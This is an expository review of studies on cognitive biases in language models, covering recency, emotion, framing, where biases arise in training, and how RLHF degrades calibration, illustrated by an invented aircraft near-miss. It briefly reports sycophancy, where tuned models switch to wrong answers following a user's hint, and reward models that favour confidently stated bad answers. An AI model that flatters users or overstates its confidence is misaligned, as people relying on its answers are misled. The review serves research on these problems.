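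Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested how strongly two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, reacted to the latest outcome. The models and 110 people chose between two options in games of 100 rounds. In one game, option A always gave zero points, while option B gave one point nine times in ten and otherwise lost ten, for an average loss of 0.1 points a round. The players didn't know the odds, but they saw the results of both options after every round.

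When B lost ten points, the models mostly avoided it in the next round and then went back to it. Keeping a running average would have prevented this. Suppose a player has seen 45 wins and five losses for B, an average of −0.1. Another loss lowers the average to −0.29, and a win in the following round raises it only to −0.27, so B still looks like a bad choice. The models behaved a little like the Americans who bought flood insurance after Hurricane Katrina and later let it lapse, though the models returned to B within two rounds.

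People did badly at this game too, choosing B 71% of the time, compared with 74% to 90% for the models. But people's reactions to a loss lasted longer. They paid the least attention to it about three rounds later, then became warier again. Across four games, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched a strategy of always picking the option that did better in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices.

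One detail of the results comes closer to near misses. Sometimes a player chose A in a round when B lost ten points, and so escaped the loss by luck. After an escape of this kind, people chose B in the next round 58% of the time, compared with 48% after a round in which B would have won. Horowitz and Plonsky explain this as an effect of surprise, which makes people switch even when the last result favoured what they were already doing. The models showed no such effect and went with whichever option had just done better. A lucky escape therefore made people bolder and the models more cautious, at least for one round. (The game had no way to vary how close the escape was, so this isn't a closeness effect.)

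In Nakayashiki's experiment with two tools, newer models hardly reacted to a chance failure unless they also read a lesson about it. Horowitz and Plonsky's models relied on the last round even when every prompt repeated the full history. The difference may come from the age of the models or from the format, since Nakayashiki's log stated how often each tool had succeeded, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models had to count the successes themselves.

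Separate evidence indicates that the format matters. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, presenting each gamble either by its odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The models fell into two groups: reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and conversational models, which mostly answer directly. The leading reasoning models nearly always chose the gamble with the better average payoff when given the odds, and usually did when given a list. The conversational models followed the average payoff much less closely when given a list. Some change is reasonable, because a gamble with a 70% chance of paying can easily pay 15 times out of 20, and a careful reader of that list would estimate 75%. Still, a conversational model might judge the invented airspace differently if the report listed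 the 40 close passes one by one instead of giving the total.

### Fear and anger

Witnesses often write about near misses in emotional language, and their emotion can be informative. A controller who was still shaking an hour later presumably thought the aircraft had come very close. But if the report already gives the distance, the controller's reaction adds little information.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in the model and then gave it tasks unrelated to the emotion. They either told the model in the prompt that it felt, say, angry, or altered the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, pushing them in a direction they had linked to anger. Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning turned on. None of the experiments covered here tested emotional reports themselves.

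In one task, the model read short accounts of civil wrongs and crimes and rated how much blame and punishment the person deserved. It chose harsher punishments when the researchers had steered it towards anger. Studies have found the same effect in people, although it is weaker when they know they will have to justify their verdicts. By analogy, a model might judge the controller in the invented incident more harshly if a furious passenger had written the report, but this would not necessarily mean that it thought a collision more likely.

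The fear results are more directly relevant to risk. The model chose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds. When the prompt included no emotion, the model switched to the gamble almost exactly when it became worth more on average. When the prompt told it to feel afraid, it practically stopped gambling, however good the odds. When the prompt made it angry, it sometimes gambled at a loss. Altering the network's internal numbers produced milder shifts, closer to those seen in people.

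Tak and colleagues also inferred from the model's choices how much weight it gave to each stated probability. When the prompt included fear, the model gave little weight to even a high chance of winning. However, it might well have repeated the odds correctly if asked and still refused the bet, much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments changed what they did without necessarily changing their estimates.

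A prompt that tells a model it feels an emotion, such as fear, may affect its answers partly because the model treats the prompt as a request to act that way. Tak and colleagues describe the model's reasoning in such cases as calm deliberation about what a frightened person would do. An incident report contains no such request. Emotion also didn't affect every judgment. For example, when the model had to decide whether someone had broken a rule, given balanced evidence and one stereotyped hint about the person, neither anger nor sadness consistently made it rely more on the stereotype. These results make it plausible that an emotional report could affect a model's verdict or advice, but they are weak evidence that it would affect the model's probability estimates.

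### Gain and loss wording

The wording experiments are the closest match to the calm and alarming versions of the invented report, because they change the words but not the odds. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version describes a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another describes a 40% chance that there won't be one. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

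The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of the comparisons. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. Only 0.63% of comparisons went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The loss wording also raised the average risk rating by 0.285 points, and the rating rose in all seven models. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 34.3% of the time when the wording changed and 7.1% of the time when the prompt was identical, so chance variation doesn't explain the changes.

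That higher risk rating is the published result most similar to a closeness effect. The models rated the action as riskier when the same facts were described in gloomier words. But they weren't estimating a probability, because the prompt had already given them one. The rating could reflect how bad a failure seemed as much as how likely it was, and the prompt didn't define the points on the scale.

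Stating both probabilities in one sentence almost removed the effect. Answers then changed in 6.7% of comparisons, about the same as for identical prompts. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing helped less, and answers still changed in 22.8% of comparisons.

Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found that only conversational models followed the frame. They described the same gambles as gains or as losses, and the choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly changed. The conversational models' choices changed a great deal, and much more than those of the 360 people who faced the same gambles. The conversational models therefore exaggerated the human bias, as the models did in the medical cases.

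The results for reasoning models conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the wording changed 33.4% of GPT-5's answers and 32.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Ge and colleagues' gambles came with exact sums and odds, so a model could calculate which was worth more and ignore the description. But the prompt about investing in a friend's startup doesn't give the size of the possible profit or loss, so a model can't calculate whether to invest. Allowing the answer "uncertain" also made small shifts visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched between "yes" and "no" in 0.2% of comparisons, so a test that counted only those reversals would have made it look almost unaffected.

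*The Bias is in the Details* fits this explanation. In one of its framing questions, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% death rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon has the higher success rate, 89%. On questions of this type, a reasoning model from DeepSeek avoided the bias in 87% of its answers, and a conversational Qwen model of the same size did so in 60%. If the explanation is right, a reasoning model might not be swayed by alarming wording when asked how probable a collision is, if the report gives the base rate, but might be swayed when asked to rate how worrying the incident was on a scale from 1 to 5.

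*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) seems at first to show much larger effects in reasoning models. Payne gave five models, including two reasoning models, a choice between safe, moderate and bold strategies with equal expected values. In a sports scenario, the models together chose the bold strategy 85.6% of the time with loss wording and 0.8% with gain wording. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shifted about as much as the others.

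But in the gain version of the match the score was level with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team was 15 points behind. A coach whose team is 15 points behind has good reason to gamble, because a cautious strategy will almost certainly lose. The models may have been responding sensibly to the score. Payne's other scenarios gave mixed results. The loss wording made all five models more cautious in a scenario about changing careers, but made little difference in one about a business merger. When he gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, without the stories, the effect disappeared.

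Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, kept the facts fixed more carefully. Their scenarios put 600 people, hectares or other units at risk, and offered a choice between saving a third of them for certain and a gamble that would save all or none. Six models answering without reasoning chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses rather than gains. Rewording the scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame moved this gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A study that tests only one wording could therefore find a large effect where a different wording would produce a small one.

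More information about the options usually, but not always, narrowed the gap. When the models could read up to four short cards about the two options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of what the cards added counted against the gamble, which could have pushed a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. The cards also described the outcomes as both kept and lost, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, describing them both ways was enough by itself to narrow the gap.

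Unlike all these pairs, "almost crashed" and "landed safely" give different information. Anyone who reads that a plan has a 60% chance of success can work out that it has a 40% chance of failure. But most flights that land safely never come near to crashing, so a reader who learns only that a flight almost crashed should raise their estimate of the danger. The two phrases become interchangeable only when the report also gives the time and distance, as the invented report does.

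Even then, the framing results are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.535 points when a good outcome had a 20% chance, but by only 0.109 when it had an 80% chance. A safe landing is far more likely than 80%, which suggests a very small effect. But their loss wording mentioned only the absence of a good outcome, while "almost crashed" names a disaster, and naming the harm may matter a great deal. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had read some of Chandramouli and Gernand's cards, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every scenario except a disease outbreak. There, the safe option meant that "400 people will die for certain", and the models chose it 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test whether this was due to the mention of deaths or to the scenario's resemblance to a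 famous textbook problem that the models had probably read.

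## Which stage of training the biases come from

A model that gives the human answer to a famous problem may have learned that answer from its training text. Other biases could enter at other stages of training, and the stage affects what would remove them. Better human ratings won't help much if the base model already had the bias, and cleaner text won't remove a bias that came from the raters. Nobody appears to have traced a closeness effect to a stage of training, so the evidence here concerns other biases.

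### Five possible sources

The most obvious source is pretraining text in which people misjudge risk. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that models unavoidably inherit biases from such text. A language model approximates how people write, so a good one also picks up much of what shapes their writing, including their prejudices. Pretraining gives it no way to separate "a nurse works in healthcare", which is true by definition, from the equally common association between nurses and women. Resnik is concerned with harmful social biases, but the argument would also apply to a forum post that treats one near miss as proof that a crash is coming. Developers could try to balance text about male and female nurses, but a habit of reasoning is harder to balance out because, as *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily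 better decision makers* points out, cognitive biases are pervasive in language and someone has to decide what the corrected version should be.

Accurate text can also mislead a model, because writers select what to report. Suppose 1,000 dangerous events lead to 10 accidents, and newspapers cover all the accidents but only 5% of the harmless events. Their archives would hold 10 accidents and about 50 near misses. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would put the chance of a dangerous event becoming an accident at 17% instead of 1%, without copying anybody's error. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work in which base models favoured rare actions over common ones, as this kind of selection would predict. No published study appears to have measured the effect of news or incident archives. Selection alone would probably raise the stated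 risk for both versions of the invented aircraft report, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a closeness effect.

A third possibility is that models learn biases from descriptions of psychology experiments. These descriptions could strengthen or weaken a bias, since a textbook gives both the mistake most people made and the correct answer.

Human ratings could add a bias during RLHF. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers about a near miss and pick the graver one 60% of the time. Developers commonly model such choices with this formula:

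P(graver answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the graver and calmer answers, and β measures how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher score. If β is 1, a 60% win rate for the graver answer means it scores 0.41 higher, and training then pushes the language model towards grave answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how raters' biases enter the scores in this way. To reduce the influence of these biases, it proposes altering β, which developers usually keep the same for all comparisons. A model trained with this method more often chose the unbiased answer from a pair. This supports the idea that ratings can transmit biases, but it doesn't show how much bias ordinary ratings add.

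A model may also misapply a sound rule of thumb that it learned on its own, such as that closer passes between aircraft suggest more dangerous airspace.

### Before and after tuning

The simplest way to look for an effect of tuning is to give the same test to a base model and its tuned version. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues did this for three classic biases, including the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. When both chances are four times as high, at 80% and 100%, many people switch to the certain $3,000, although the $4,000 gamble is still worth more on average.

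Another was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. The control version used arguments about made-up things, such as "All zint are thade", about which a model has no prior beliefs. Each score in the table is the share of tempting answers in the test version minus the share in the control version, so zero means no bias and 1 is the maximum. The two figures are for the base model and the tuned model.

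| Tendency | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a certain gain | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Accepting valid arguments more often when the conclusion is believable | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Rejecting invalid arguments more often when the conclusion is unbelievable | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

All the scores rose, although the rise in T5's preference for a certain gain was not statistically significant. The tuned GPT-3 in the table had also had RLHF. An earlier version with instruction tuning but no RLHF scored 0.24 for the certainty effect, compared with 0.67 afterwards. That suggests human ratings made the bias worse, but OpenAI didn't publish exactly how the versions differed. T5 and Mistral became more biased with instruction tuning alone, so ratings can't be the only cause. The third bias in the study, the decoy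 effect, gave less consistent results. (In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior third option changes which of the first two people prefer.)

A base model may have acquired a bias in pretraining even if it scores low. In the decoy test, the base GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, and a model that ignores what the options say can't show a preference for certainty. When the researchers gave the base Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. Mistral had apparently acquired the bias in pretraining, and tuning only taught it to answer the question. The other base models' scores stayed low, however.

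Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found a much sharper contrast between base and tuned models in how they respond to misleading cues. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a user's remark that "C" seemed right or a distracting fact. The base Llama 3.1 switched to the wrong answer 11 times, and its tuned version about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model switched less than 5% as often as the tuned one. A weaker base model would have had fewer chances to switch, because it would have answered fewer questions correctly without the cue, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 500-fold difference.

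The fifth family was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched more often than its tuned version (5,580 times compared with about 3,680), possibly because Qwen's developers had used tuned models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. If so, a bias in a base model might have come from the people who rated an earlier model's answers rather than from human text.

The last sentence of the alarming report is more like these cues than like a choice between gambles. "The second aircraft would have hit the first" adds no facts, but it hints at the answer the writer expects. If a closeness effect comes from following such hints, Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that tuning is the likelier source. If it comes from associations between words, such as "no alarm sounded" and "crash", pretraining is the likelier source.

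Tuning can also produce biases that people don't have. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases came from fine-tuning. *CogBias* puts biases like these in a separate family that comes from the training process and has no direct human counterpart. A model that leans towards "no" might give that answer both when asked whether an airspace is safe and when asked whether it is dangerous. A researcher who asked only one of those questions could mistake the lean for a judgment about risk.

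### Swapping the tuning data

If tuning creates biases, models that share tuning data should have similar biases. Itzhak and colleagues tested this in their 2025 data-swapping experiment, described earlier, with the base models OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model three times on each dataset, with different random starting conditions, and recorded each tuned model's bias scores as a list of 32 numbers. They then checked whether grouping the lists by base model or by tuning data put more similar lists together.

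The researchers compared these groupings using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the models in a group resemble each other more than they resemble those in the other group. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more than the tuning data, but 0.104 is low, and most of the variation between models has some other explanation. Chance explains part of it, because some biases changed considerably when the researchers repeated the same tuning.

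The direction of particular biases is easier to interpret. With their original tuning data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments with believable conclusions. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 above it. Itzhak and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on either OLMo's dataset (Tulu-2) or a new one (ShareGPT).

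This seems to contradict the 2023 study, in which base models showed hardly any bias. Both findings can be right if pretraining largely determines which biases a model is prone to, and tuning determines how strongly they show. Itzhak and colleagues favour this view and call the hidden tendency a latent bias. It fits the result for the base Mistral, which showed a preference for certainty once it was given a few examples. But to save computing power, the researchers tuned OLMo and T5 with a method that adjusts far fewer numbers than full training does, so their results may understate what tuning can change.

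Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through four stages of training. They studied a simpler kind of bias, in which a model keeps giving the same answer when many would do. After instruction tuning, the model answered "Monarch" every time it was asked for a random popular butterfly, and 93% of the time when the question was set in an everyday situation, such as choosing what to print on a birthday invitation. Vo and colleagues call this a deep bias. When asked for a random number, the model gave 42 in 73% of its answers, but in only 13% when the question was set in everyday situations, so they call this bias shallow.

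The share of questions with a deep bias rose only from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% in the final one, while the share with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After instruction tuning, the deepest biases were also about three times as likely as the shallowest to match the base model's favourite answer (62.3% compared with 20.7%). If risk judgments follow the same pattern, a closeness effect that disappears when one alarming sentence is paraphrased probably came from tuning, and one that survives many paraphrases probably came from pretraining. This is a large extrapolation from questions about butterflies, but it would be easy to test.

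The cleaner test mentioned earlier, which changes only the pretraining text, is already possible with small models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models whose developers had varied only the mix of pretraining text. Leaving out Reddit, for example, brought gender stereotyping closer to neutral on both tests. But the choice of text often affected different stereotypes differently. Scores also varied by chance, differing by 19 percentage points for stereotypes about physical appearance among ten even smaller models that differed only in their random starting conditions.

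Yahia and colleagues also found that stereotypes appear early. One model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time it was learning to produce fluent language, and the overall level changed little in later training. Its bias towards a stereotype tended to be stronger when the stereotype's words appeared together more often in the training text, which supports the idea that base models learn associations from how often words occur together. However, a stereotype is much simpler than a judgment about an accident, and the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, not the advice it would give.

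### Disguising familiar experiments

Researchers can test whether a model is repeating what it has read by changing the story and numbers in a problem but keeping its structure. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (August 2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih went further and invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that the currencies had equal value, but that people had chosen, for example, 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice is almost no evidence of which currency people prefer, since 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured the Tenit when choosing for themselves, about as strongly as in a version where people had shown a real preference by accepting fewer Tenits over more Tanas. In its explanations, GPT-4o always inferred a human preference from the uninformative choices.

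In another experiment, the models read about fictitious people who were either loss averse or unusually willing to risk losses, then made their own choices about whether to accept a series of bets. Qwen weighed losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about risk-takers. GPT-4o moved in the same direction, but by less. The models copied 43 people about as closely as they copied 10,583.

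So models can copy human behaviour when they have little reason to, even in an experiment they have never seen. But as in the experiment with the abstract, the prompt included the behaviour, which could have hinted at the expected answer, like Gupta and colleagues' cues.

One comparison in the same study suggests that training on descriptions of a bias may not have the same effect. Economists and psychologists have written about loss aversion for decades, often reporting that losses weigh about twice as heavily as gains, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal of this work. Yet without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o weighed losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains, and Qwen gave losses slightly less weight than gains. If descriptions of a bias in the training text were enough to cause it, both models should have been strongly loss averse. Later training may have suppressed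 the effect, or the models may have learned from the same literature that loss aversion is a mistake.

### Beliefs and preferences in stronger models

If models simply reproduced human errors, better models should reproduce them more faithfully. Early evidence for this was mixed. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues compared two sizes of tuned T5, and the larger one scored higher on three measures of bias and lower on two. One of the lower scores was misleading, because the larger model made more mistakes on the control arguments, which were about made-up things, and this narrowed the gap between test and control.

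Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a clearer pattern by separating beliefs from preferences. Questions about beliefs ask what is true or probable and have a correct answer, while questions about preferences ask which option to choose. They counted a choice as irrational if it broke the rules of expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. On ten questions about beliefs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash gave five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro gave all ten. On six questions about preferences, however, Anthropic's newer and larger models were less rational. The old Claude 2 gave one human-like answer, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku gave three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four.

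Many of these questions come from famous papers, so the larger models may have memorized the correct answers. A forecasting task avoids this problem by using newly generated numbers. Models predicted the next values in a random series where each value depended partly on the one before. Like people, the small models overestimated how long a high or low value would last, while the larger models' estimates were close to correct. So at least some of the improvement in beliefs was probably real.

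Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have better beliefs because they have more data and computing power, and that their preferences are more human-like partly because of RLHF. They didn't test either explanation. The models they studied date from 2023 and 2024, and six questions are very few to establish a trend in preferences.

A later model, GPT-5, gave far more consistent probability estimates than people did. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, repeated a study in which Americans had estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states in 2020. They ran the model 553 times, each time giving it the age, sex, education and home state of an original participant. The two candidates' chances in a state should add up to 100%. People's answers missed this total by an average of 25 percentage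 points, and GPT-5's by 0.004.

That near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 could see its last seven answers and the questions about single states came first, in a block of six. After putting Trump's chance in Ohio at 60%, it only had to subtract that from 100% to get Biden's. People also answered these questions in one block, but did much worse. On the harder questions about combinations of states, GPT-5 rated two results together as more probable than one of them alone in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

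The remaining errors also followed a different pattern from people's. People who often made this mistake were no more likely than others to make the opposite one, rating "either A or B" as less probable than A or B alone. In GPT-5, the two error rates were almost perfectly correlated across runs (0.97, compared with 0.03 for people). This suggests a single cause within the model rather than a copy of human reasoning, and it is some of the better evidence that a model can make a human-looking mistake through a different process.

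Consistent probabilities don't rule out a closeness effect. A model could estimate a 1% chance of a collision and a 99% chance of no collision after reading the calm report, then 3% and 97% after reading the alarming one. Each pair adds up to 100%, but nothing in the facts justifies the change from 1% to 3%.

Judging a near miss involves both beliefs and preferences. An estimate of the probability of a collision is a belief, while a decision to close the airspace or send inspectors also depends on how much risk is acceptable and what the precautions cost. If both of Bini and colleagues' trends continued, a strong model would give nearly the same probability after calm and alarming reports, but its recommendations would still depend on the wording, as people's do. It would resemble the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, who chose differently after reading about near misses without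 necessarily changing their estimates. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes a similar pattern in investing, where cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed the models' recommendations.

The prediction about beliefs has better support than the one about preferences. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases in management decisions. Only anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number, went in the same direction as in people. All seven models leaned the opposite way on framing, loss aversion and two other biases, but with five questions per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. The models may have learned to avoid the textbook errors and overcorrected. The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts that answered without reasoning.

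Kraishan found no availability bias, the one of the six biases most closely related to the proximity heuristic. That is mildly encouraging for probability estimates, but the reversals make it hard to predict what a current model would recommend after a near miss. It might recommend more precautions after the alarming report, as people probably would, or discount the alarming sentence so heavily that it recommended fewer.

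## What human-feedback training does to calibration

RLHF can distort a model's probability estimates even when the report it is judging isn't misleading. The evidence comes mostly from quiz questions and forecasts, and none of the studies below varied how close an accident seemed. They are relevant to how much to trust a model's stated risk even before anyone changes the wording of the report.

### Measuring calibration

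Suppose a model reads 100 incident reports, gives each incident a 20% chance of recurring within a year, and five recur. To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. They calculate the gap between the average estimate and the actual frequency in each bin. Then they average the gaps, weighting each by the number of estimates in its bin. Here every estimate falls in one bin, so the ECE is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

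The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the incident recurs and 0 if it doesn't:

(5 × 0.8² + 95 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.07

If the model had given a probability of 5% for every report, it would have scored 0.0475. Lower scores are better, and any other single figure for all 100 reports would have scored worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, stating the true probability gives the best score on average.

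A model that gives an estimate of 5% for every report has an ECE of zero, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which report to read first. Researchers measure how well a model ranks reports with the AUROC, the chance that an incident that recurred got a higher estimate than one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration.

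### Answer words and stated numbers

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in two ways. One is to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers before it writes one. If asked whether an incident will recur, for example, it may assign 0.2 to "yes" and 0.8 to "no". Developers of commercial models often don't give access to these probabilities, so researchers may instead ask the model to state a number. The model writes "20%" as it would write any other text, and this figure may not match the probability it assigned to "yes".

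*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) used American census records to test models' predictions about individual people. Instruction tuning generally made the probabilities that models assigned to answer words less well calibrated, but improved the calibration of the probabilities they stated as numbers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern of activity inside models that tracked whether an answer was right and another, nearly unrelated pattern that tracked the confidence the model stated. A model may therefore contain better information about its own accuracy than it reports.

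The numbers that models state are also coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that conversational models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers to one set of questions, and reasoning models in 61.1%. A model that answers only in multiples of 5% cannot express a risk of one in 50,000.

### How human feedback can cause overconfidence

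Pretraining favours accurate probabilities because developers score each prediction with a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how this could carry over from single words to whole answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right only 60% of the time. It would score better if it moved some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, so training should close the gap between confidence and accuracy. This works only if the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

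The reward in RLHF does not favour calibrated probabilities. If raters prefer "no" to "yes" in 60% of comparisons, a model that says "no" 60% of the time matches the raters, but a model that always says "no" earns a higher average reward. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model was badly miscalibrated after RLHF, and largely corrected this by flattening its probabilities with one fixed setting. With two possible answers, that setting would lower a probability of 97% to 80%. According to the paper, heavier training might do damage that this adjustment can't undo.

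Raters may also prefer answers that sound confident. When collisions are rare, too much confidence that none will happen would lower the stated risk, whereas the preference for grave answers described earlier would raise it.

### Before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities for answers A to D closely matched how often those answers were correct. After post-training, the match was significantly worse. The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

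Studies disagree about which stage of training does more harm to calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning did significant damage and that RLHF then added little. But when Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, the one tuned on example answers was still fairly well calibrated. The damage appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The 2023 paper also found that poorly distributed synthetic instruction data made calibration worse still, so its models may have had less calibration left to lose when RLHF began.

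A wider survey by Nakkiran and colleagues, with more than 650 evaluations, found the same general pattern. They asked each question 50 times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Base models that answered briefly were nearly always well calibrated, even very small ones, while many post-trained models were overconfident. But base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right but only slightly more frequent than the alternatives.

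*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training, having each version rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were mostly high after preference training and more widely spread before it.

Leng and colleagues then tested reward models, the programs that score answers during RLHF. They attached a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a random low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the high rating a better score, even when the answer was bad. This is good evidence about reward models but weaker evidence about people, because no human raters took part. The data used to train reward models rarely include numerical ratings, so the bias may come from a tendency to score confident prose highly, or from something else.

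One of their remedies scores the answer without its rating and then adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse. The other remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence only on good answers. This cut the expected calibration error of a small Llama model by 6.44 percentage points on school maths problems.

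Both remedies use the existing preferences to decide which answers are good. If raters favour grave answers about near misses, either remedy would teach a model to give those answers confidently.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

Much recent training uses no human ratings. Developers give reasoning models problems with checkable answers and assign a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a right answer reached by sound reasoning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks have the same flaw, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

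Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². Better answers therefore still earn more. Other proper scoring rules can fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, a fifty-fifty answer honestly labelled as such would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong, say that it was certainly wrong, and collect zero.

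Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on questions of this kind and the average ECE on six other tests.

| Training | Same kind of question | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
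| Reward with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time, so an ECE of 0.37 is what 100% confidence in every answer would produce. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it roughly halved the base model's error, but confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. A developer who trained a model this way on quizzes couldn't assume it would be well calibrated on incident reports.

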